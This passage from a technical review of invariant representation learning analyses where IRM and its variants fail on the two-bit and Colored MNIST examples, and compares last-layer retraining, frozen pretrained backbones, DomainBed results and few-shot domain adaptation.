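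The construction relies on a property of high-dimensional normal distributions. If each of d features has variance 1, a case almost always lies at a distance of about √d from the mean. Draw a ball of radius √(εd), with ε > 1, around each training mean μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e. These balls contain almost all the training data. Then define φ as follows:

- If z_e lies in one of the balls, φ outputs z_c and replaces z_e with zeros.
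- If z_e lies outside all the balls, φ outputs both z_c and z_e.

The linear head is the one ERM would fit to all the features. Inside the balls, the representation sets the unstable features to zero, so the predictor uses only the stable ones. Outside the balls, the predictor is the same as ERM's.

The share of training cases outside the balls is at most exp(−d·min(ε−1, (ε−1)²)/8). For d = 100 and ε = 2, this is fewer than four in a million, so even a large dataset may contain none. The gradient penalty is roughly proportional to the square of this share. But in a new domain whose mean is far enough from all the balls, nearly every case lies outside them. If that domain also reverses the relation between the unstable features and the label strongly enough, the predictor's error can exceed 97%. This last result assumes the training domains are similar enough for ERM's weights to work in each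 of them.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training may often favour this predictor because its risk is lower than the invariant predictor's on the few cases outside the balls. Kamath and colleagues point out that the training domains in this construction barely overlap, so φ can memorise them.

Freezing φ and refitting the head might repair the predictor. If no training case lies outside the balls, the unstable coordinates of φ(X) are zero throughout the training data, and a ridge penalty sets their weights to zero. The refitted predictor then uses only stable features everywhere. But a network could implement the original predictor with a φ that outputs the log-odds directly, and the head would then have no separate weights on the unstable features for the penalty to remove.

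### A test of scale only

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, also uses a weaker test. It fixes the head at 1, so that φ(X) is itself the prediction, and checks whether multiplying this prediction by a slightly different number would lower the risk in any training domain. The penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to that number. For square loss, it is zero if

𝔼[φ(X)²] = 𝔼[φ(X)·Y]

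in every training domain. This is a single equation per domain, whereas exact invariance requires the mean of Y to agree at every value of φ(X).

In the two-bit example, let φ(X) = w₁·X1 + w₂·X2. The correlations of shape and colour with the label are a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The equation becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·a·b = w₁·a + w₂·b

Both sides are linear in b, so if the equation holds for two values of β, it holds for all of them. The zero predictor and the shape-only predictor (w₁ = a, w₂ = 0) are solutions. Kamath and colleagues, who credit Léon Bottou with the derivation, give two more:

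w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These solutions exist only if a² > 1/2, so α must be below 0.146 or above 0.854. With the usual α = 0.25, the scalar test therefore selects shape, as it should. With α = 0.1 and training domains β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, it selects a predictor with a weight of 0.63 on shape and 0.33 on colour, because this predictor has the lowest training risk of the four solutions. The table gives the square losses.

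| Domain | ERM | Exact IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.25 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.9 (test) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the test domain, but the predictions they list imply 0.30. The scalar version does worse than ERM by either figure. All three predictors classify by shape and are wrong 10% of the time in every domain, so their results differ only because of their confidence. When shape is +1, changing the colour moves the scalar solution's output from 0.96 to 0.29.

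A stronger penalty makes the problem worse, because it raises the weight on colour from ERM's 0.25 towards 0.33. Adding training domains doesn't help either as long as the average β stays below about 0.28, because the scalar test still selects the same predictor.

Suppose a developer freezes this scalar output as the representation. It takes four values, ±0.96 and ±0.29, so both bits can be recovered from each value. An unrestricted head fitted to the pooled data therefore returns the ERM predictor, and the test loss falls from 0.38 to 0.30, still above the 0.18 achieved using shape. A linear head leaves the loss at 0.38 because a slope of 1 is best in every domain, including β = 0.9. The excess risk among linear heads is therefore zero in every domain, so no test restricted to linear heads could detect that this representation uses colour.

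Subspace recovery from means would succeed here. Among cases with label +1, the mean of the shape bit is 0.8 in both training domains, while the mean of the colour bit is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. The method would keep only shape, because its mean is the same in both domains.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with these settings, using 100 random hyperparameter choices. IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, and for each method the network with the best training objective did about as well as always predicting 0. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM here, but it only lost the advantage it has at α = 0.25. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately, a design closer to the two-bit model.

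### Low training loss hides unstable features

The scalar penalty can also be small because the training loss is small. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in every training domain is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative can change. If the derivative is g, a suitable step in the scaling factor lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). The risk cannot fall below zero, so g² is at most 2L times the risk.

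Suppose α = 0.25 and colour is wrong in 1% of cases in one training domain and 2% in the other. The predictor 0.97·X2, which uses only colour, has a total training loss of 0.059 and a penalty of about 0.0001 in each domain. In a domain where colour is wrong in 90% of cases (β = 0.9), its penalty would be 2.9. The shape-only predictor has no penalty but a total training loss of 0.75, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than this colour predictor's only if the penalty's weight exceeds about 3,700.

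Similarity between the training domains matters, although it does not appear in the theorem, because an unstable feature can produce a low total loss only if it predicts well in all of them. Large networks add to the problem because a network that fits nearly every training label has a training loss and a penalty close to zero, whatever features it uses.

As a remedy, Yoshida and Slavakis compute the squared derivative for each case before averaging, then give extra weight to the training domain with the largest average. They can also give the other domains negative weight, to imitate domains more extreme than those in the data. They report better accuracy and calibration than other versions of IRM on image datasets. But the new penalty also depends on random errors in the labels, so it no longer measures invariance alone. In the standard two-bit example, it is 0.19 for the shape-only predictor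 in every domain and 0 for a constant prediction of 0.

### Small samples

Sampling noise can make even the shape bit fail an exact test of invariance. Kamath and colleagues simulate this with three domains where α = 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these values, scalar IRM returns the shape-only predictor. When they change (α, β) slightly in each domain, for example from (0.25, 0.1) to (0.245, 0.105) in the first, scalar IRM returns the zero predictor, because no other predictor passes the test exactly.

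IRMv1 tolerates such noise if its penalty is weak, but switches abruptly to the zero predictor as the penalty grows. A suitable penalty strength therefore depends on the amount of data. Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting any head whose excess risk is at most some small ε in each training domain, but leave open how to implement this.

Any tolerance large enough to accept shape despite sampling noise may also accept an unstable feature. Suppose colour predicts the wrong label in 20% of cases in one training domain and 25% in another. With 100 labelled cases per domain, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 5 points, so colour would usually pass a test for equal error rates. With 1,000 cases per domain, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the test would usually detect the difference.

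Guarantees for small samples don't remove this difficulty. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) studies ERM with a penalty on complex predictors, not methods for finding invariance. Its main bound limits how much the average risk in new domains can exceed the training error. One term in the bound shrinks as the sample grows or the penalty becomes stronger. The proof does not fully support the stated rate, because it multiplies the deviation by the sample size even though the risk is already an average.

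The other term is proportional to the average distance between the training domains and the new ones, and training cannot reduce it. For training domains β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and a test domain β = 0.9, this term alone is 1.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in the most important case of the two-bit example.

### Do larger shifts between training domains help?

If similar training domains make unstable features look stable, more varied domains should help. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) tested this on Colored MNIST with two pairs of training domains. Colour disagreed with the label in 10% and 20% of cases in the first pair, and in 10% and 50% in the second. The test domain was the same for both pairs, with colour disagreeing with the label in 90% of cases (β = 0.9).

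Training with the larger shift raised ERM's test accuracy from 28.3% to 49.5% and IRM's from 15.2% to 57.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 64.5%. Swapping the colours of images from the domain with β = 0.1 changed ERM's accuracy by 54.7 percentage points after training with the smaller shift and by 32.7 points after training with the larger one, so the larger shift reduced the network's reliance on colour but did not eliminate it.

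Raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 in one domain makes the domains less alike, but it also raises colour's average error from 15% to 30%. ERM ignores which domain a case comes from, so if the domains are equally large, training on β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 gives it the same pooled distribution as training on two identical domains with β = 0.3. ERM's improvement must therefore come from colour becoming less reliable on average, not from the greater difference between the domains. At 30%, colour is wrong more often than shape, so an ideal ERM predictor would already classify by shape.

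IRM does use domain membership, and it gained 42 points while ERM gained 21, which suggests that the shift helped IRM. A comparison with β = 0.3 in both domains would show how much.

Zheng and Teng also support their claim with a theorem, but it cannot be correct as stated because it bounds the error of any estimate, even a constant that ignores the data.

### The information-bottleneck constraint

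More varied domains are not always available, so some researchers have changed the training objective instead. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for variability in the predictor's output. The penalty is meant for tasks where the stable features contain all the input's information about the label.

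IRM can fail in such tasks even though the unstable features do not improve accuracy. Suppose shape always equals the label, and colour is a noisy copy of shape. A linear classifier with weight 1 on shape and 0.9 on colour makes no mistakes in training, because shape always outweighs colour, so it satisfies IRM for 0-1 loss with any number of training domains. If a new camera doubles the intensity of the colours, the effective weight on colour becomes 1.8, and the classifier errs whenever colour and shape disagree.

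The bottleneck selects the predictor whose output has the least entropy among those with low enough training risk. If colour agrees with shape 90% of the time, an output that reveals both has 1.47 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for shape alone. The bottleneck removes colour because it adds entropy without improving accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues prove that for linear classification of this kind, ERM with the bottleneck works in every domain, even where unstable features take values that never occurred in training. The theorem assumes that, in the training domains, the unstable features are linear functions of the stable ones plus noise.

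It also requires the stable features in new domains to stay within the range covered in training. They prove that without this assumption, no method can guarantee the lowest possible error if a gap separates the two classes in the training data. Several boundaries fit in the gap, and a new domain may contain cases that these boundaries classify differently.

In the standard two-bit example, the bottleneck alone doesn't help, because shape and colour each have one bit of entropy and colour gives the lower training loss. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with IRM. They prove that the combination also works for linear regression when unstable features carry extra information about the label, provided there are more than twice as many training domains as input dimensions.

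The practical version penalises the variance of the output but still uses IRMv1's scalar test, so it does not fix the failure at α = 0.1. All four predictors that pass that test have a square loss of ½(1 − v), where v is the variance of their output. Adding a penalty γ·v changes the objective to ½ + (γ − ½)·v. If γ is below ½, the predictor with the largest variance minimises the objective, and that predictor uses colour. If γ is above ½, the zero predictor minimises it. At γ = ½ all four predictors tie, so no value of γ makes the shape predictor the unique minimiser.

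Simulations support the view that the two penalties address different problems, but also show that they are hard to combine. In a linear test where stable features contained all the label information, the error with three training domains was 42% for ERM and 45% for IRM, and adding a bottleneck to either method reduced it to 0%. With six domains, the error was 2% for ERM with a bottleneck but 43% for IRM with a bottleneck. In another test, where unstable features carried extra label information, IRM did best with six domains. Its error was 14%, compared with 19% for IRM with a bottleneck and 26% for ERM with a bottleneck. With three domains, every method was close to guessing.

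Ahuja and colleagues apply the bottleneck to the final output, so, as with calibration, the guarantee does not cover a new head on a hidden layer. Applying the bottleneck to the hidden layer risks removing stable information, as Vuong and colleagues found on PACS.

### Transfer risk minimisation

Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, test the representation by moving heads between domains. For each training domain, they fit the best head on φ and measure its risk in whichever other training domain is worst for it. The sum of these risks is the transfer risk of φ:

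T(φ) = Σ_s max over t ≠ s of Rₜ(wₛ∘φ)

Here wₛ is the best head in domain s. This resembles the game that Ruan and colleagues use to score representations, except that all the domains come from the training data. It compares complete heads, whereas IRMv1 compares only their scale.

A representation that is not invariant can still have low transfer risk by being accurate in all the training domains. The table compares two representations in the two-bit example under square loss, with unrestricted heads.

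| α | Training domains | Transfer risk: both bits | Transfer risk: shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | β = 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | β = 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | β = 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | β = 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Minimising transfer risk keeps colour when the training domains are similar and drops it when they differ enough. In the standard example (the first row), it wrongly keeps colour, while exact IRM drops it.

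A developer with a frozen φ could turn transfer risk into excess risk by subtracting the lowest risk that any head on φ achieves in each test domain. With unlimited data, shape then has an excess risk of exactly zero. In the third row, keeping both bits gives an excess risk of only about 0.002 in each direction, which a modest sample could not distinguish from zero. Yet at β = 0.9, the head fitted to the pooled data on the same representation has an excess risk of 0.19.

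Xu and Jaakkola prove that transfer risk can detect a predictor like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Their proof changes the construction by leaving one training domain outside the balls, so φ keeps the unstable features there. It also assumes that these features relate to the label in a sufficiently opposite way in another training domain. A head fitted in that other domain then fails in the one outside the balls, which raises the transfer risk. In the original construction, every training domain lies inside the balls, so heads from different domains disagree only on the few cases outside. The transfer risk therefore barely rises and doesn't detect the predictor.

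The experiments are more encouraging than the two-bit calculation. Xu and Jaakkola used a pretrained network and chose hyperparameters by accuracy in the training domains. Their method averaged 77.5% accuracy on unseen styles in PACS, compared with 74.1% for both ERM and IRM. On OfficeHome, it reached 59.7%, compared with 56.8% for both. When photographs were the unseen style in PACS, however, it scored 93.7%, below ERM's 94.8%.

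The full method also accounts for how each domain's best head changes as φ changes, which requires approximately inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Without this adjustment, the method still averaged 76.9% on PACS and 59.4% on OfficeHome, so most of the gain came from testing heads outside the domain they were fitted in. Xu and Jaakkola trained the representation together with its heads, and their final predictor used a head trained on all the domains.

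## What experiments with frozen representations show

Most experiments on invariance train the representation and the head together, so a gain in a new domain could come from either. Freezing φ separates the two causes, because researchers can then vary either φ or the head's training data while holding the other fixed.

### An invariant encoder and a biased training set

Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, put the whole burden on φ. They fit the head to data in which a nuisance factor predicts the label perfectly. Their method needs two datasets:

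- The representative set resembles the data the predictor will meet in use. It has labels for the nuisance factor but not for Y, and the two are nearly unrelated.
- The training set has labels for Y, but in the hardest version the nuisance factor matches Y in every case.

The researchers train the encoder only on the representative set. As in DANN, they train it against an adversary, which here predicts the nuisance factor from φ(X). The encoder must also preserve the rest of the input. One version uses an invertible network whose output is split into a small part that captures the nuisance factor and a large part that serves as φ(X). The other version is an autoencoder whose decoder receives the nuisance factor separately, so φ(X) does not need to encode it. To inspect the invertible version, the researchers set the small part to zero and run the network backwards. This procedure, called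 "null-sampling", produces an image of the information φ(X) retains.

In one experiment, classifiers were trained to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the nuisance factor. Gender and label coincided in every training image. On ordinary test images, the classifier reached 83% accuracy with the invertible encoder and 82% with the autoencoder, while a network trained on the original images reached 61%. That network's rate of "smiling" predictions differed between men and women by 63 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the invertible encoder and 5 for the autoencoder.

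Accuracy depended on how much φ removed. The invertible network has about 12,000 outputs. When the researchers reserved one or three of them for gender, accuracy was 60%, about the same as without an encoder. With five or ten it was 84%, and with 50 it fell to 68%, presumably because the reserved outputs also contained useful information.

The two-bit example shows why the method needs the representative set. In a training set with β = 0, colour equals the label and shape agrees with colour 75% of the time. An adversary that predicts colour would therefore push φ to discard shape. At β = 0.5, shape and colour are independent, so the adversary cannot predict colour from φ(X) = X1 better than chance. Once φ keeps only shape, the value of β in the head's training data no longer matters.

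Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that an invertible network guarantees a useful φ, because φ(X) must contain any information about the label that the small part lacks. The two-bit example is a counterexample at β = 0.5, where the encoder could put colour in the small part and X1·X2 in φ(X). Neither predicts the label on its own, although together they determine the shape. X1·X2 is independent of colour, so the adversary could not predict colour from it, but a head trained on it would do no better than chance. The CelebA encoders evidently did not learn this solution, but the objective doesn't exclude it.

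The null-samples also show that makeup, hair length and skin tone often changed along with gender, because these attributes correlate with it in the photographs. The method also did worse when the representative set came from another source. In a test with coloured digits, the researchers trained the encoders on coloured letters, clothes and Japanese characters instead. The invertible network then left some colour in φ(X), while the autoencoder sometimes turned one digit into another.

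### Ordinary features and a balanced training set

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a whole network with ERM and then freeze everything except the head. They replace the head with a new linear one, which they fit to a small dataset in which every combination of label and nuisance factor is equally common.

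The main example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background, and the rarest of the four bird-background groups makes up only 56 of 4,795 images. The measure of robustness is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. The other tasks are recognising blond hair in CelebA, where the nuisance factor is gender; classifying the logical relation between two sentences in MultiNLI, where it is negation words; and detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, where it is mentions of demographic groups. The mean accuracy in the table weights the groups by their frequency in the training data.

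| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: new head | Mean: ERM | Mean: new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The worst-group results are at most three points below group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it performs worst. Mean accuracy falls because the nuisance factor helps prediction on data that resemble the training set.

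The new head can only work if the frozen features contain the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with a network trained only on images of birds against their matching backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds even though its head relied on the backgrounds.

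This success doesn't show that the features are invariant. Suppose φ keeps both bits of the two-bit example, which violates all four invariance conditions. Balancing the four combinations of label and colour gives β = 0.5, where colour is uninformative, so the new head is the shape-only predictor. A head fitted to the original training data on the same φ would predict from colour. The new head doesn't meet the best-head standard, because the best head on both bits changes with β, but it has the smallest worst-case error. The balanced dataset serves the same purpose as Koyama and Yamaguchi's studio.

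In some earlier experiments, retraining the head helped even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set, which seemed to challenge this explanation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the features of different groups merge during training but remain distinct on held-out data, but they found little evidence of this. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data constant. They also gave the ERM networks the held-out cases to make the comparison fair.

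Retraining tended to beat ERM only if the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did worse if they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of a new head closely tracked that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with correlations above 0.9. Hill and colleagues also explain why some methods work without group labels. One of them gives more weight to cases that the first network gets wrong, which tend to come from minority groups. Perfect balance isn't always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI declined as the groups approached equal size.

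### What a new head cannot undo

Using a nuisance factor doesn't help a head trained on balanced data, but the head may be unable to separate that factor from the stable features. Suppose a network merges the two bits into a single feature, X1 + X2. When the bits disagree, the feature is 0 and no head can do better than chance. The error on balanced data is 37.5%, compared with 25% for shape alone. At β = 0.9 the bits disagree in 70% of cases, and the same head's error rises to 57.5%.

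In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured this kind of mixing in images of a handwritten digit next to a photograph. The photograph determines the label, while the digit only correlates with it. They replaced one half of the image at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change under ERM, 81.6% after they retrained the head on balanced data, and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation.

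Chew and Wang trace much of the problem to average pooling, in which many image networks average each feature over all positions. Before pooling, the digit and the photograph activate the same features but at different positions. They replaced the average with a small trainable module that weights positions differently for each image. Training this module and the head together on the balanced data raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, this did no better than retraining the head alone.

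Their results also suggest that last-layer retraining works partly because of pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues started their image networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Chew and Wang used a smaller network with random initial weights, and on Waterbirds the new head raised minority-group accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%. The two studies also differ in other ways, so pretraining may not fully explain the gap between their results.

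Worst-group accuracy can make the method look better than it is, as a medical example shows. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, classified photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases in the training data showed a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the balanced data.

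| Group | ERM | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points on the group where ERM is least accurate, which Le and colleagues define as the worst group. But benign cases without a patch became the new worst group, so the lowest accuracy in the table rose by only 13 points. For both diagnoses, the new head is also much more accurate with a patch than without one, possibly because it distinguishes pasted patches from real ones. Activation maps also suggest that the patch still affects its predictions. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the features, but some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

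Retraining the head also has a limited effect on a network's tendency to classify images by texture rather than shape. Kirichenko and colleagues used test images whose shape and texture indicate different objects. A network trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of them by shape. Training a new head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

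### Adjusting the features of each domain

Balancing requires labels for the nuisance factor, at least on a small dataset. The method Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) propose in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* needs only domain labels. It also starts with features from ERM. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the motivation was that a last layer trained on the target domain performed well on such features. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is fitting a robust head rather than learning better features.

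For each training domain, the method subtracts the mean of φ(X) and multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. In every domain, the adjusted features then have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The method trains a single linear head on the adjusted features from all the domains. For a new domain, the developer can compute the adjustment from unlabelled inputs or estimate it from the training domains.

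If one clinic's camera doubles a feature and adds a constant, the adjustment removes both changes. It cannot correct a feature whose relation to the label reverses. In the two-bit example, both bits already have mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain, so the adjustment only removes the correlation between them. A linear head fitted by least squares to the adjusted training domains β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 still follows the colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time at β = 0.9.

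Subtracting the mean of φ(X) also causes a problem when label frequencies change. If a disease is rarer in a new clinic, the mean moves for that reason alone, and subtracting it shifts the head's inputs. Sharma and Tapadiva's rescaling of blood-cell features addressed this by giving each predicted cell type equal weight.

### Frozen backbones and fine-tuning

Large pretrained image models, often called backbones, are now a common choice for φ. Their developers didn't train them to satisfy any of the four invariance conditions. CLIP learns to match images with texts, DINOv2 learns from a curated collection of unlabeled images, EVA02 combines CLIP's features with the prediction of hidden parts of images, and Radio learns to imitate several other models. None of these objectives uses the domains or labels of the later task.

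In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested such backbones on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "car". They trained on 24,966 frames from a video game and tested on three collections of real street scenes. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. The researchers compared updating the whole backbone, freezing it and training only the segmentation head, and using their own method, Rein-G. Rein-G keeps the original weights frozen and inserts small trainable modules between the layers. These modules have at most about 1% as many parameters as the backbone.

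| Backbone | Full fine-tuning | Frozen | Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 61.7 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 62.0 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| CLIP Large | 53.0 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| EVA02 Large | 62.5 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| Radio Giant | 66.4 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Freezing helped DINOv2, made almost no difference for CLIP, and hurt EVA02 and Radio. When the training domain was real daytime street scenes, freezing still raised DINOv2's score by about 1.5 points, but it lowered CLIP's by 4.5 points and EVA02's and Radio's by more than 7. Whether to freeze therefore depends on the backbone, and the advantage that *Why Invariance is Not Enough* found for freezing in its biomedical comparison may not hold for other models.

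Rein-G had the best score for every backbone in the table. Wei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in full fine-tuning, which reached a lower training loss but did worse in the new domains. In one exception outside the table, full fine-tuning of EVA02 on real scenes scored 69.0 and Rein-G scored 67.5. Rein-G's representation is not strictly frozen, because its modules learn from the labelled training domain. The prediction loss therefore influences the representation, though through far fewer parameters than in full fine-tuning.

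*GIFT* (2026) reports a similar advantage for light tuning in object detection. The method rotates the weights in DINOv2's attention layers, which preserves the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, and then rescales individual features. The training data were clear street scenes, and the test images had 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. On these images, the method's average detection score was 43.5, compared with 29.3 for a frozen backbone. On a second dataset, with real changes in weather and light, it scored 59.4, compared with 54.1 for the frozen backbone and 54.2 to 57.5 for other light tuning methods.

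Much of this gain came from better detection in general rather than greater robustness to corruption. In the first test, tuning raised the score on clean images from 44.0 to 62.7, a larger increase than on corrupted images. The frozen model kept 67% of its clean score under corruption, and the tuned model kept 69%.

*GIFT* attributes its results to the geometry of the pretrained features, meaning how strongly they correlate with one another. These correlations change little when images are corrupted, and the paper argues that unconstrained tuning damages them. Its measurements support this only in part, because a competing method, Cauvis, altered the correlations more than the standard method LoRA did (0.19 against 0.11) but scored higher in the weather test (57.5 against 54.9). Stable correlations between features also don't imply that the best head stays the same, because they don't measure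 how the features relate to the label.

In these experiments, the head learned only from the training domain, without balancing, so differences between frozen backbones must come from the representation. Frozen DINOv2 Large scored almost 13 points higher than frozen CLIP in segmentation. This agrees with evidence from frozen CLIP on DomainBed that robustness depends heavily on pretraining.

### Why invariance methods rarely beat ERM on benchmarks

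*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare domain generalisation methods using the same network and the same kind of hyperparameter search for each. None of the methods tested, which included IRM and DANN, beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average over seven datasets.

One explanation is that developers have to choose hyperparameters without data from the test domain. Choosing them for accuracy in the training domains favours unstable features, as in the two-bit example, and can undo the effect of an invariance penalty. Another explanation, from Vuong and colleagues, is that the penalties discard stable information. A third, from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, is that a better representation adds little if ERM already learns the necessary features.

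The results also depend on the choice of datasets, because a predictor that ignores unstable features has an advantage only if those features' relation to the label changes enough between domains. Most of Dong and colleagues' lead over ERM came from Colored MNIST, the one DomainBed dataset built to reverse a correlation.

ERM looks much worse on benchmarks that single out cases where a correlation fails. In Chew and Wang's comparison of nine methods on six such datasets, ERM had the lowest minority-group accuracy on all six. How much the other methods improved on ERM depended on the information they had about the nuisance factor. On Spuco-Animals, a task with four kinds of animal and misleading backgrounds, ERM reached 39.8%. Three methods that had to infer the nuisance factor from the training loss reached 40.2% to 45.7%. Three that received labels for it reached 59.2% to 65.4%, and two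 of these only reweighted or subsampled the data. Retraining the head on balanced data gave 63.2%.

Recent comparisons have not overturned the DomainBed result. Vuong and colleagues' 2025 method improved on ERM by less than weight averaging did, which uses no invariance penalty. Kostin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about causal methods in 2026.

With large backbones, which parameters are trained can matter more than which domain generalisation method is used. Wei and colleagues added two augmentation methods designed for domain generalisation to DINOv2 Large, which raised the segmentation score by 1.1 and 1.5 points under full fine-tuning, and by 0.6 and 0.1 points with a frozen backbone. Freezing the backbone instead of fine-tuning it, with neither method added, raised the score by 3.9 points.

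## Using the domain-specific information that the representation discards

A predictor that ignores unstable features loses accuracy wherever those features are informative. In the two-bit example at β = 0.9, it loses 15 percentage points. Researchers have tried to recover this accuracy with a few labelled cases from the new domain, with unlabelled cases from it, and with no data from it.

### The limit on stable features

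Let Xₛ be the stable features and Xᵤ the unstable ones. Under cross-entropy, also called log loss, the lowest risk that any head on Xₛ can reach in domain e is the conditional entropy Hₑ(Y | Xₛ). This is the average uncertainty about the label given Xₛ. Diaz and colleagues prove in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* that if Xᵤ adds information about the label in every domain, the best predictor from both kinds of feature has a strictly lower risk in every domain. The proof rests on one identity:

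Hₑ(Y | Xₛ, Xᵤ) = Hₑ(Y | Xₛ) − Iₑ(Y; Xᵤ | Xₛ)

The last term is the information that Xᵤ gives about Y beyond what Xₛ gives. It is positive if Xᵤ adds any information and zero otherwise. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same strict gap for squared error.

The proposition also states that Hₑ(Y | Xₛ) is equal in all domains. Sufficiency alone does not imply this, because the distribution of Xₛ can change across domains, but the inequality within each domain doesn't depend on this equality.

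In the two-bit example, a predictor that uses only shape has a log loss of 0.562 in every domain. The best predictor for each domain that uses both shape and colour has a log loss of 0.277 at β = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.415 at β = 0.2. The gap shrinks as β approaches 0.5, where colour does not improve the prediction.

### With a few labels from the new domain

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, keep a stable predictor g(X) and add a correction for each domain:

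log-odds in domain e = g(X) + Mₑ·h(X)

Here h(X) contains the unstable features and Mₑ is a linear map. The functions g and h stay frozen, so a few labels from the new domain are used only to fit Mₑ.

In the two-bit example, g(X) = 1.10·X1, h(X) = X2, and Mₑ is the single number log((1 − β)/β), which is 2.20 at β = 0.1 and −2.20 at β = 0.9. Suppose a developer estimates Mₑ by counting how often colour disagrees with the label in ten labelled cases. Colour then outweighs shape only if it agrees with the label in at least eight of the ten, or disagrees in at least eight. At β = 0.9, it disagrees in at least eight with probability 93%, which gives an average accuracy of 89%. At β = 0.5, colour is uninformative, but with only ten labels it will still outweigh shape 11% of the time, and the error then rises from 25% to 50%.

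Training has to separate g from h first. Jiang and Veitch assume an anti-causal graph in which the stable part of the input does not influence the unstable part, so g(X) and h(X) are independent given the label. Jiang and Veitch therefore penalise a simple measure of dependence, the average of g(X) times the deviation of h(X) from its mean for that label. This measure is zero when g(X) and h(X) are independent given the label, but it can also be zero when they are not, so the penalty does not guarantee a correct separation.

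They tested the method, called ACTIR, on two-bit data and coloured digits. In both, β was 0.05 and 0.3 in the training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. The comparison included MAML, which trains a network to adapt quickly. The table gives test accuracy before and after adjusting the last layer with ten labels.

| Method | Two bits: before | Two bits: after | Digits: before | Digits: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
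| ERM | 10.0% | 11.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| MAML | 17.1% | 44.0% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 74.8% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 85.3% |

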